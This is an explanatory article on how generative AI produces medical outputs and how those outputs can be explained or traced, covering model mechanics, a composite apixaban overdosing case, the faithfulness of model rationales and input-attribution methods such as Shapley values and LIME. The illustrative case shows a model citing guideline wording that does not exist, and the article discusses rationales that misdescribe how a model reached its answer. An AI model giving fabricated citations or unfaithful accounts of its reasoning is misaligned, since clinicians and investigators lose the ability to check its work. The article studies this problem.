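# Explaining and Tracing the Outputs of Generative AI in Medicine

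## How generative models produce medical outputs

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images or other data after training on large collections of existing examples. In medicine, it drafts consultation notes and radiology reports, summarizes patient records, answers questions about diagnosis and dosing, and produces clearer versions of noisy scans. An output is the result it produces for a single case. Clinicians act on outputs, and some are wrong, so it matters whether anyone can trace an output back to what produced it.

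The outputs of older medical software were often easy to trace. A rule-based drug-interaction checker, for example, raises an alert because a programmer wrote a particular rule, and anyone with access to the program can find and read that rule. A generative model computes each output from the input and from millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developers adjusted automatically during training, so there is no such rule to look up.

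### Where medicine uses them

US hospitals adopted generative AI quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reported 77% for 2025, based on a survey of 2,203 hospitals. Part of the increase may come from a wider definition, because the earlier paper's title refers to tools integrated with electronic health records, and the 2025 figure was 61% when counting only integrated tools.

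Hospitals most often use generative models to draft visit notes. Of the hospitals that Richwine and colleagues surveyed, 73% had ambient documentation software, which records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note from it. The next most common generative uses are suggesting billing codes (45%) and writing patient-portal messages (42%). Fewer hospitals generate discharge summaries (34%) or summarise charts for nursing handoff (33%) or a patient's transfer to other care (26%). Some 54% use AI for clinical decision support, meaning advice on diagnosis or treatment, but the survey question did not separate generative models from older software that only calculates a risk.

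Physicians' own reports are lower and more varied. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of respondents had at least one AI application in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were uncertain which applications their practice offered. Of the respondents, 39% used AI for research summaries, 30% for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, and 28% for chart summaries. Only 17% used it to assist diagnosis. Uptake has been slower elsewhere, at least until recently. The survey *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026) found that 14% of 1,003 British general practitioners were using ambient note software in August 2025.

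Radiologists use generative models to draft reports. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,980 readings with model-drafted reports in live care at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois. Documentation became 15.5% more efficient, and radiologists who rated the reports found no change in accuracy. The other main use in radiology is image reconstruction. Scans that use less radiation or take less time produce noisier images, and a model generates a cleaner version for the radiologist to read.

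### From a record to a sentence

A language model is a generative model for text. It computes with numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each one a number. A model's vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, has 262,000 (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025). Most tokens are whole words, but tokenisers tend to split specialised terms. For example, a standard tokeniser splits "Spirometry", a breathing test, into "Spi", "rom" and "etry" (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *From Token to Token Pair*).

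The record of a single stay in intensive care can exceed 64,000 tokens, which is more than many models accept at once, so developers have compressed the record or left parts of it out. The model's input may therefore differ from the record on the clinician's screen.

Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the lengthened text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Zhu and colleagues write the probability of a whole output as a product:

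$$p(G \mid X) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(g_k \mid X, g_1, \ldots, g_{k-1})$$

Here $X$ is the input (the record plus the question), $G$ is the output, $g_k$ is its $k$-th token and $K$ is its length. Each factor depends on the input and on everything the model has already written, so an early choice affects all the later ones. A 300-word note involves several hundred such choices. Because the model cannot remove a token it has written, it can correct an error only later in the text.

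A system commonly either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose that after the words "opacity in the" a model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4. Sampling will produce "right" in about four drafts out of ten. Taking the top token removes this variation, but it produces "left" every time, even if the opacity is on the right. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. High values flatten the probabilities and make unlikely tokens more frequent, and zero means always taking the top token. Google's team used a temperature of zero when it tested MedGemma on medical tasks. Even this setting does not guarantee that a hospital can reproduce an output months later, because the model or the record may have changed.

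Small uncertainties compound over a note. If a note has 400 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole note is about 0.018, so sampling from the same model with the same input would produce that exact note less than 2% of the time. Most of the variants would differ only in wording, but a few might differ in a dose.

### Layers and attention

The probabilities come out of a stack of layers. The smaller version of MedGemma has 34 of them, as *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, 2,560 of them in this case, called an embedding. Each layer then adds two updates to the list. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets this out in one line:

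$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Each layer adds two contributions to each token's list of numbers, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward network processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

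Attention lets a model use context to interpret each token. For each token, the model computes a weight for every other token available to it, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The token "discharge" starts with the same embedding in "discharge summary" and "purulent discharge", but attention to the neighbouring words gives it a different representation in each phrase. Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, compare the process to a clinician reading a chart who, on seeing "fever", looks to the chills and raised white cell count and passes over a recent trip or a fall. To an infectious-disease physician, however, the trip may be the most important line in the chart. The model computes its weights using parameters set during training, not written rules about what is relevant to a fever. Each layer computes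 several sets of weights in parallel.

Developers first train a generative model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then tune it on examples of good answers and, often, on people's rankings of its answers, which makes it more likely to give the kind of response people prefer. Training spreads what the model learns about a drug or a medical guideline across parameters that also serve other purposes, rather than storing it as a separate item that someone could later retrieve.

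Outsiders cannot examine even the parameters of many commercial models. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* notes that OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's architecture, size or training data, whereas anyone can download and run MedGemma.

### Written reasoning and retrieval

Many systems now produce written reasoning, also called chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that accompanies the answer and usually comes before it. At first, users obtained it by asking for intermediate steps. The review *Critique of impure reason* describes the later "large reasoning models", beginning with OpenAI's o1 series, which developers trained to write at length before answering. The model still generates the reasoning token by token, as described above, and each step becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. Written reasoning can improve an answer in this way, but a false step also feeds into what follows.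 Experiments are needed to determine whether the text shows how the model actually reached its answer.

Retrieval supplies the model with material it might otherwise lack. Before the model answers, a search program looks through a collection, such as a hospital's guidelines or the patient's own record, and copies the best-matching passages into the input. The model then generates its answer as usual, and attention can draw on the tokens in those passages. Developers use retrieval to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or invented. Having the right passage in the input makes a correct answer more likely, but it does not guarantee that the answer will agree with the passage.

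### Images as input and as output

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, after converting each image into a form that the language model can treat as tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this conversion for Gemma 3, the general-purpose Google model on which MedGemma is built. Software resizes the image to 896 by 896 pixels and divides it into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A separate network, the image encoder, computes a list of numbers for each patch. Averaging reduces the 4,096 lists to 256 visual tokens, and a final step converts these to the same length as word embeddings. Each visual token corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, although the encoder has already mixed in information from the rest of the image.

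A model generates a chest X-ray report like any other text, one token at a time. *CWCD* (2026) describes the model as predicting each token from the image, the prompt and the words of the report so far. The phrase "no pneumothorax" therefore depends partly on the pixels and partly on which words usually follow the preceding phrase in reports, and a reader of the finished report cannot separate the two influences. The reports can still be good. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) cites a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports.

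Systems that generate images usually use a diffusion model. In training, developers repeatedly add a little random noise to real images until almost nothing else is left. A network learns to predict the noise at each stage so that software can subtract it. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step until a realistic image remains. Nakamura and colleagues explain that further input can steer these steps. A text prompt produces an image that fits a description, and a low-dose CT or fast MRI scan produces a cleaner version of that scan. Different starting noise generally leads to a somewhat different image. The result consists of pixels, not words or tokens that a reader could question one at a time. Some pixels follow closely from the measurement, and others from what the network learned about other people's scans.

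### The apixaban case

The example used throughout comes from Xu (2026), *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on legal liability for generative AI. It is an illustrative composite, and the patient is not real.

An 82-year-old patient has newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. The patient weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL, a sign of reduced kidney function. In a cardiology clinic, the physician asks the hospital's language model to summarise the record and recommend a dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots. The model extracts the age, weight, kidney function and diagnosis correctly. It then recommends apixaban 5 mg twice daily and states that the patient does not meet the criteria for a lower dose, citing guideline wording that does not exist. The physician, short of time, finds the rationale convincing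 and approves the order. The patient later has a severe bleed and needs intensive care.

The dose is wrong. For stroke prevention in this condition, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, last revised in April 2025, gives a dose of 5 mg twice daily for most patients and 2.5 mg twice daily for those who meet at least two of three criteria.

| Criterion for the lower dose | This patient | Met? |
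| --- | --- | --- |
| Age 80 years or over | 82 years | Yes |
| Body weight 60 kg or under | 58 kg | Yes |
| Serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or over | 1.7 mg/dL | Yes |

Errors of this kind are plausible. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) asked four chatbots whether 100 geriatric patients' medication needed adjusting for kidney function, and scored 1,600 answers. Three of the chatbots gave worse answers for patients with poorer kidney function. The correlations were weak, though, and the study doesn't give an error rate for current systems because the chatbots date from October 2024.

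The mechanisms described above only slightly narrow down what could have happened in Xu's case. The model received the values, since it repeated them correctly. At some point it computed probabilities for what should follow "apixaban" and selected the token for 5. Perhaps 5 mg was the more common continuation in the training text because it is the dose for most patients. A retrieval program might also have supplied a misleading passage, or sampling might have selected the less probable token. If the model wrote the dose first, the rationale cannot have produced it and is only a likely continuation of a text that already contained the error. If the rationale came first, its false statement about the criteria may have led to the dose.

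Xu argues that such a recommendation is actually based on a series of probability distributions over tokens, which no clinician can inspect as a chain of reasoning, and that a rationale from the same model is just more output. If that is right, the rationale is the most readable part of the note but the least useful for establishing where the output came from, which is what a physician checking the order or an investigator reviewing the bleed would want to know.

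## What it means to attribute an output to an interpretable pathway

In Xu's apixaban case, the physician read a rationale that was medically false. It may also have misdescribed how the model arrived at 5 mg. A pharmacist could quickly check the medical claim against the prescribing information, but that wouldn't show whether the rationale described the model's process accurately. Discussions of "explainable" medical AI often confuse these two kinds of accuracy, partly because everyday words such as "reason" and "basis" can refer either to the medical justification or to the model's process.

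### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

An explanation is an account of why the model produced the output, while a justification gives reasons why the output is medically right, whether or not those reasons influenced the model. If the model had recommended 2.5 mg, the patient's age, weight and creatinine would have justified that dose even if the model had picked it by chance. "The model gave 5 mg because that dose was the most common one in its training text" might be a correct explanation, but it would not justify the dose.

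Attributing an output to an interpretable pathway means claiming that a particular series of steps, which a person can follow, led to that output. People can find such a claim convincing even when it is false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output.

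They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany the correct answers, but the highlights would never show what the model had used. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Users' approval isn't evidence either, because anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

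The same problem affects physicians who rate a model's rationale. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the tools medical educators use to score the reasoning in trainees' notes. Raters using one tool, Revised-IDEA, agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Such tools generally assume that the written reasons reflect the trainee's actual thinking. A high score for a model would show that its text contains good clinical reasoning, which Jiang and colleagues call "expressed" reasoning, but not that this reasoning led to the answer.

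### Readable by design or explained afterwards

Developers can build a model to be readable from the start, or they can explain an unreadable one afterwards. MYCIN, an early program that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics, was readable from the start, though it never entered routine clinical use. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) describes how MYCIN applied logical inference to human-readable symbols and could provide a trace of its steps.

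In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for readable models wherever the stakes are high. If a model consists of a short list of rules, those rules are a faithful explanation of its output because they are what the model computes. Post-hoc explanation commonly adds a second model that imitates the first, but the imitation can't be perfect, because a perfect one could replace the original.

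Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. For example, some researchers treated attention weights as readable by design until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Each position seems right about different models. Anyone can follow a three-rule list from top to bottom, so there is little left to test. But one readable component in a large network may leave most of the computation unexplained. Rudin's argument is also strongest for structured data, such as ages and counts of past events, where simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. It seems weaker for generative tasks such as drafting a discharge summary, which a short list of rules probably could not do.

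### What happened, why, and for whom

Explainability concerns why the model produced an output, while traceability concerns what happened: which model version ran, which record entries and retrieved passages it was given, and who approved the result. In the apixaban case, a good trace could show that a retrieval program had supplied a misleading passage, but not that the passage caused the wrong dose, since the model might have given 5 mg without it.

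Liu, Chen and Ko (2026) argue in *From principles to practice* that, for generative AI, hospitals are often better off implementing explainability as traceability and verifiability. They would link generated statements to sources and timestamps where feasible, and distinguish retrieved text from the model's synthesis. This is practical, but a link shows a clinician where to check a statement, not why the model made it. Xu presents traceability more cautiously, as a complement to explainability.

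Holzinger and colleagues distinguish explainability, a property of the system, from causability, which depends on the reader. An explainable system shows which parts of the model or its representations contributed to a result. Causability is the extent to which an explanation gives an expert causal understanding, and they would measure it as designers measure usability, by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular setting. A diagram of thousands of internal features might explain an output and still have almost no causability for a cardiologist between patients. A false rationale can also be quick to read and satisfying, so the measure needs some care. Testing causal understanding guards against this only if the tester knows what the true causes were.

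### Four conditions

A genuine interpretable pathway has to meet four conditions:

1. Its steps caused the output.
2. It leaves out nothing that mattered to the output.
3. A clinician can read it.
4. It concerns this case, not the model's behaviour in general.

An intervention can test the first condition. An investigator changes a step, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the output changes as that step implies. Let $s'$ be the altered step, $Y(s')$ the output that the system then produces, and $R(s')$ the output that the altered step implies. The step passes if

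$$Y(s') = R(s')$$

for a range of alterations, including some that imply no change.

Suppose a model first writes that the patient meets all three criteria for the lower apixaban dose, with the values, and then recommends 2.5 mg. The investigator edits the written assessment and lets the model continue from the edited text. If the assessment determines the dose, the results should be these:

| Written assessment | Criteria met | Dose implied |
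| --- | --- | --- |
| 82 years, 58 kg, creatinine 1.7 mg/dL (unedited) | 3 | 2.5 mg |
| 72 years, 58 kg, creatinine 1.7 mg/dL | 2 | 2.5 mg |
| 72 years, 75 kg, creatinine 1.7 mg/dL | 1 | 5 mg |
| 72 years, 75 kg, creatinine 1.0 mg/dL | 0 | 5 mg |

Changing the age alone should leave the dose as it was, because two criteria are enough. An investigator who looked only for changed outputs would wrongly conclude that age played no part. Jiang and colleagues point out that experiments that remove one reasoning step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that other steps duplicate. Not every change should count as a pass, either. If editing the age made the model recommend a different drug, the step would have influenced the output, but not in the way its content implies.

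Sampling makes outputs vary between runs, so the investigator needs many runs of each version. The patient's record still contains the true age. If the dose matches that age despite the edited text, the age probably did not affect the dose through the written step.

If a model writes its rationale after giving the dose, editing the rationale cannot change the dose, so the edit tests nothing. The rationale might still describe the causes correctly, but to find out, the investigator has to change the facts in the input. MamaBench, one of the tests that Jiang and colleagues review, does this with 217 pairs of case descriptions in maternal and child health. Within each pair, a single clinical detail changes the correct diagnosis. If a model changes its diagnosis accordingly, it has responded to the detail, though any reasons it wrote may still be unfaithful.

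Matching a model's outputs is weaker evidence of how it works than an intervention. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simpler model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so COMPAS could have produced those scores without using race. Changing only the race in a file and checking whether the score changes would test the accusation directly.

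The second condition, completeness, is harder to meet. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two relevant measures for explanations that rank parts of the input. Comprehensiveness is how much removing the top-ranked parts changes the output, and sufficiency is how closely those parts alone reproduce it. An explanation that does well on both may still omit what the model did with those parts. Rudin shows one photograph for which the maps of the image regions behind two possible labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", look essentially the same. Similarly, a radiologist cannot tell from a highlighted patch of lung whether the model responded to the opacity or to the tube lying over it.

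Completeness also conflicts with readability. A full account of a large model's computation would include billions of operations, and any summary loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect no method to be strictly faithful and call for grading faithfulness by degree, which may differ between tasks and kinds of input. For a dosing recommendation, a reasonable standard is that the account may omit whatever affected only the wording but must include anything that would have changed the drug, dose or frequency.

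The fourth condition excludes general statements such as "the model tends to recommend lower doses for older patients". Rudin would call these summaries of predictions. They can be true and useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, but the patient in question may be an exception.

### Right answers, wrong answers

Suppose a model recommends 2.5 mg for the 82-year-old and correctly writes that all three criteria apply, but would have recommended 2.5 mg for anyone over 80. The dose and justification are correct, but the explanation is unfaithful. Nobody would notice the fault with this patient, but the model would also recommend 2.5 mg for an 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has normal kidney function, which is half the proper dose and gives too little protection against stroke. If the model had written "over 80, so the lower dose", and that had been its full reasoning, the explanation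 would have met all four conditions and a physician could have seen that the rule was wrong. Much of the reason for having a genuine pathway is to expose medical errors like this one.

In Xu's case, the model gave a wrong dose with reasons that look sound. If the false statement about the criteria led to the dose, correcting the statement would have corrected the dose. But the model might have given 5 mg whatever it wrote about the criteria. The rationale would then neither justify nor explain the dose, and a developer who tried to improve the model's handling of the criteria would be fixing the wrong thing. The physician could have rejected the order from the label alone, but the developer needs to know whether the false statement led to the dose.

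### A doctor explains a hunch

Defenders of AI sometimes reply that doctors cannot always explain their decisions either. Holzinger and colleagues, who want explainable systems, concede the point. *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* describes a sudden sense of alarm about a patient that a general practitioner may find difficult to explain rationally. Suppose a doctor sends a coughing child to hospital because of such a feeling and later writes "referred because of pallor and fast breathing". Those signs may have led to the referral, or the doctor may have settled on them as reasons afterwards.

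Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave the classic evidence for doubting people's explanations of their own behaviour. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. Students explained their answers with reasons such as Tide being the best-known brand. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer "why" questions from general theories about what plausibly causes what. When the real cause is also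 a plausible one, their explanation is correct, but not because they observed the cause.

The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and other factors may have mattered more to their choices. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, suggests that a shopper may hear "why did you choose these?" as a request to justify the choice rather than report its causes. The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection concerns only the process. If so, the shoppers' ignorance of the position effect does not show that they misreported how they decided. Leaving out such an influence would still be a serious gap in a medical pathway, because it may be what an investigator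 is looking for.

Newer experiments have found more accurate self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Participants also judged their weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. Unlike a clinician acting on a hunch, though, participants had the attributes listed for them on a screen.

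Doctors did less well on a similar task. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, asked 35 British general practitioners how likely they would be to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs in 130 imaginary cases, each described by 13 cues, and then how much each cue had influenced them. Most overestimated the number of cues they had used. Of 34 doctors interviewed, 28 said that evidence of arteriosclerosis made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a statistically significant effect on the decisions of only 6 of the 33 whose data were usable. Doctors who said they had ignored a cue usually had, but saying they had used one was not a reliable sign that it had affected their decisions. Part of this gap may come from the method, because Evans and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to every doctor's decisions. Morris and colleagues criticise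 older research for assuming that everyone weighs and adds up all the attributes, when many people use simpler rules.

Outsiders can sometimes find causes that the doctor cannot name. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) studied 8,394 children with coughs in English general practice. Clinicians reported a feeling that something was wrong in 20% of them. Given one child who had prompted the feeling and one who had not, a statistical model using recorded symptoms, signs and the clinician's experience would score the first child higher about 82% of the time. Crackles in the chest were the strongest predictor. The clinicians recorded their feeling after filling in the symptoms on the same form, which may have strengthened the link. Even without that problem, the result would not meet the fourth condition for any one referral, because it describes a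 pattern across many consultations.

Language models can also sometimes report on themselves. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models on example decisions that followed randomly chosen preference weights, without stating the weights in the training text. The models could report those weights, and further training made their reports more accurate, including those about preferences the researchers had not instilled. This resembles the experiment of Morris and colleagues more than a clinical rationale, but it shows that a model's account of itself can be accurate.

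The comparison with doctors therefore gives no general reason to accept or dismiss a model's stated reasons. Doctors' and models' explanations both need testing, but a model's are easier to test because an investigator can rerun the same case with one step changed, which is impossible with a physician who remembers the patient.

### The argument for checkable outputs

A common argument for models that show their reasoning has four premises:

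1. Clinicians should act only on outputs whose basis they can check.
2. Checking the basis requires the reasons that produced the output.
3. Models can state reasons.
4. The stated reasons are the ones that produced the output.

The conclusion is that clinicians can therefore check the outputs of such models and may act on those that pass. This does not quite follow, because premise 2 makes the reasons necessary for checking, not sufficient. The argument also needs a premise that clinicians have the time and knowledge to use them. The meaning of "basis" can also shift between the premises. If it means the medical grounds for an output, premise 1 sounds like ordinary good practice, but premise 2 needs defending, because a physician can look up a dose without knowing how the model chose it. If it means the causes of the output, premise 2 is nearly true by definition, and premise 1 is the controversial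 one.

US regulators have adopted something close to premise 1. Xu describes FDA guidance under which certain decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Testing premise 1 requires comparing how patients fare when clinicians check outputs and sometimes reject them with how patients fare when clinicians follow a system whose error rate is known and low. If clinicians overrule more correct outputs than wrong ones, requiring a check could harm patients.

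To test premise 2, an experiment could give two groups of clinicians the same outputs, some of them wrong. One group would also get the sources needed to verify the outputs, and the other would get a pathway already shown to be faithful. The researchers would then count the errors each group catches. The results might well differ between a drug dose, which has a published reference, and a scan-based prediction that no other test can confirm in time.

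Premise 3 needs the least evidence because models already write fluent reasons on request. Researchers would still have to measure whether clinicians can follow those reasons, and a causability scale could help.

Testing premise 4 requires interventions. Physicians can rate a model's stated reasons highly, the reasons can agree with an expert's, and the answer can be correct, even if those reasons had no effect on the output. A suitable test would repeat the apixaban table over many cases and models, and compare the dose that each altered assessment implies with the dose the model gives.

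## Measuring which parts of the input mattered

The input is the simplest place to look for the causes of an output. Input attribution gives each word, value or image region a score for how much it contributed to one output. Researchers developed most of these methods for models that predict a risk or classify an image. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* lists mortality prediction, sepsis and cancer treatment among the methods' clinical uses. The scores are hard to interpret even for a rule as short as the one for apixaban, and generative models add further difficulties.

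### Removing one value at a time

Ablation means removing or blanking one element of the input to see whether the output changes. Suppose a model follows the label exactly and recommends 2.5 mg for Xu's patient, who meets all three criteria for the lower dose. If an investigator changes just one value (age, weight or creatinine) so that it no longer meets its criterion, the model still recommends 2.5 mg because the other two criteria are enough. Each value therefore scores 0, even though the lower dose depends entirely on these three values.

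The scores are zero because any two of the causes are enough to produce the lower dose without the third. A model that ignored the record and gave every patient 2.5 mg would also get three zeros. So would a model that always gave 5 mg, which could explain the error in Xu's case. Single ablation therefore cannot distinguish a model that applies the rule perfectly from one that ignores the patient's record.

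The investigator also has to decide whether to delete a part of the input or replace it. If the creatinine result is deleted, a language model may request it, treat it as normal, or infer it from a mention of kidney disease elsewhere in the record. Replacing the patient's 1.7 mg/dL with 1.0 instead tests what the model would recommend if the patient's kidneys worked well. The calculations below use replacement.

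### Shapley values

Shapley values handle redundancy by testing combinations. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the three criteria, and the winnings are the change from 5 mg to 2.5 mg. The calculation starts from a baseline patient who meets no criterion and adds the real patient's age, weight and creatinine one at a time, in every possible order. A criterion's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders:

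$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ criteria, and $S$ is a set that does not include criterion $i$. The value $v(S)$ is 1 if the model recommends 2.5 mg when the patient meets only the criteria in $S$, and 0 if it recommends 5 mg. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For age, the sum has four terms:

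| Criteria already added | Share of orders | Dose before adding age | Dose after | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 5 mg | 5 mg | 0 |
| Weight | 1/6 | 5 mg | 2.5 mg | 1/6 |
| Creatinine | 1/6 | 5 mg | 2.5 mg | 1/6 |
| Weight and creatinine | 1/3 | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | 0 |

Age changes the dose only when it comes second, so its value is 1/3. The same calculation gives weight and creatinine 1/3 each, and the three values add up to the difference between this patient and the baseline.

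Shapley values depend on the baseline. If the baseline is another 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has normal kidneys, age scores 0 because it is the same in both patients, while weight and creatinine score 1/2 each. These results and the earlier ones are all correct, but they measure different things. Single ablation measures whether the dose would have changed if one value had been different, and Shapley values divide credit for the difference from a chosen baseline among the inputs. The importance of the patient's age is therefore undefined until someone specifies the method and, for Shapley values, the baseline.

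Neither score reveals the rule. The table compares three models that would all give Xu's patient 2.5 mg:

| Rule the model follows | Single ablation, each criterion | Shapley value, each criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one criterion is enough | 0 | 1/3 |
| Any two are enough | 0 | 1/3 |
| All three are needed | 1 | 1/3 |

The one-criterion rule would give half the proper dose to a patient whose only risk factor is age, but even someone who had both sets of scores could not tell it from the correct two-criteria rule. Changing two values at once would distinguish them, because only the model with the correct rule would switch from 2.5 mg to 5 mg.

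### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the input by randomly removing words, values or patches of an image, and runs the complex model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original, and uses the weights in that sum as the scores.

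The apixaban rule has only eight combinations of met and unmet criteria. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum gives each criterion a score of 1/2. If the software gives almost all the weight to the original and the copies with one change, each score falls towards 0, because none of those copies changes the dose. Ablation, Shapley values and LIME can therefore give 0, 1/3 and 1/2 respectively for the same value in the same patient, even with one perfectly understood model. The equally weighted fit is also poor, predicting 1.25 for a patient who meets all three criteria when the true value is 1, because no weighted sum can reproduce a two-of-three rule exactly.

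### Attention weights and gradients

Attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already produces them when it runs. Each weight shows only how much information one part of one layer mixed in from another token. A large weight does not establish that the token affected the output, because later layers may not use that information. A model with dozens of layers also produces many sets of weights that need not agree, so the investigator has to choose among them or combine them.

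Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each part of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define the basic version as $\partial S/\partial x$, where $S$ is the model's score for an output and $x$ is the input. For the apixaban rule the gradient is zero, since a patient aged 82 and one month gets the same dose as a patient aged 82. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by adding up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $b$ to the real one. Element $j$ of the input, such as one pixel, then gets the score

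$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}\right|_{b+u(x-b)} du$$

The user has to choose a baseline here too. For a scan it might be a black image, although black also means air on an X-ray.

Colouring each pixel by its score produces a heat map, also called a saliency map. Grad-CAM, which many medical papers use, takes the gradient at a late layer of an image network rather than at the pixels, so its maps show smooth blobs instead of scattered dots.

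### What generation adds

A risk calculator produces one number to explain, but a consultation note may have 400 tokens. If the input record has 60,000 tokens, there are 24 million pairs of input and output tokens. Most of these pairs concern wording, so an investigator would normally pick out the few output tokens that matter clinically, such as the number in a dose.

Testing combinations also takes a lot of computation. Exact Shapley values for three criteria need 8 runs of the model, but 20 findings need more than a million, because each extra element doubles the number. Software therefore tests a sample of the combinations, or scores whole groups of words or pixels together. Grouping loses detail, but testing single words can be misleading anyway, since deleting "no" from "no active bleeding" adds a finding to the record.

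Another problem is that a model can express the same conclusion in different words. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026) scrambled the patches of medical images and compared a model's responses before and after. The final answer was the same for 51.8% of questions, but the full text was identical for only 0.3%, so comparing the full text alone would suggest that the model was extremely sensitive to the image.

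One solution is to keep the original output and recompute its probability with part of the input missing. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, do this for regions of a scan. They black out region $c$ and add up the falls in log-probability over all $T$ tokens of the original answer:

$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\bigl(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c, q, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

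Here $x$ is the scan, $\tilde{x}_c$ is the scan without the region, $q$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$. This takes one run per region and no sampling. The maximum with zero excludes anything in the scan that pointed away from the answer.

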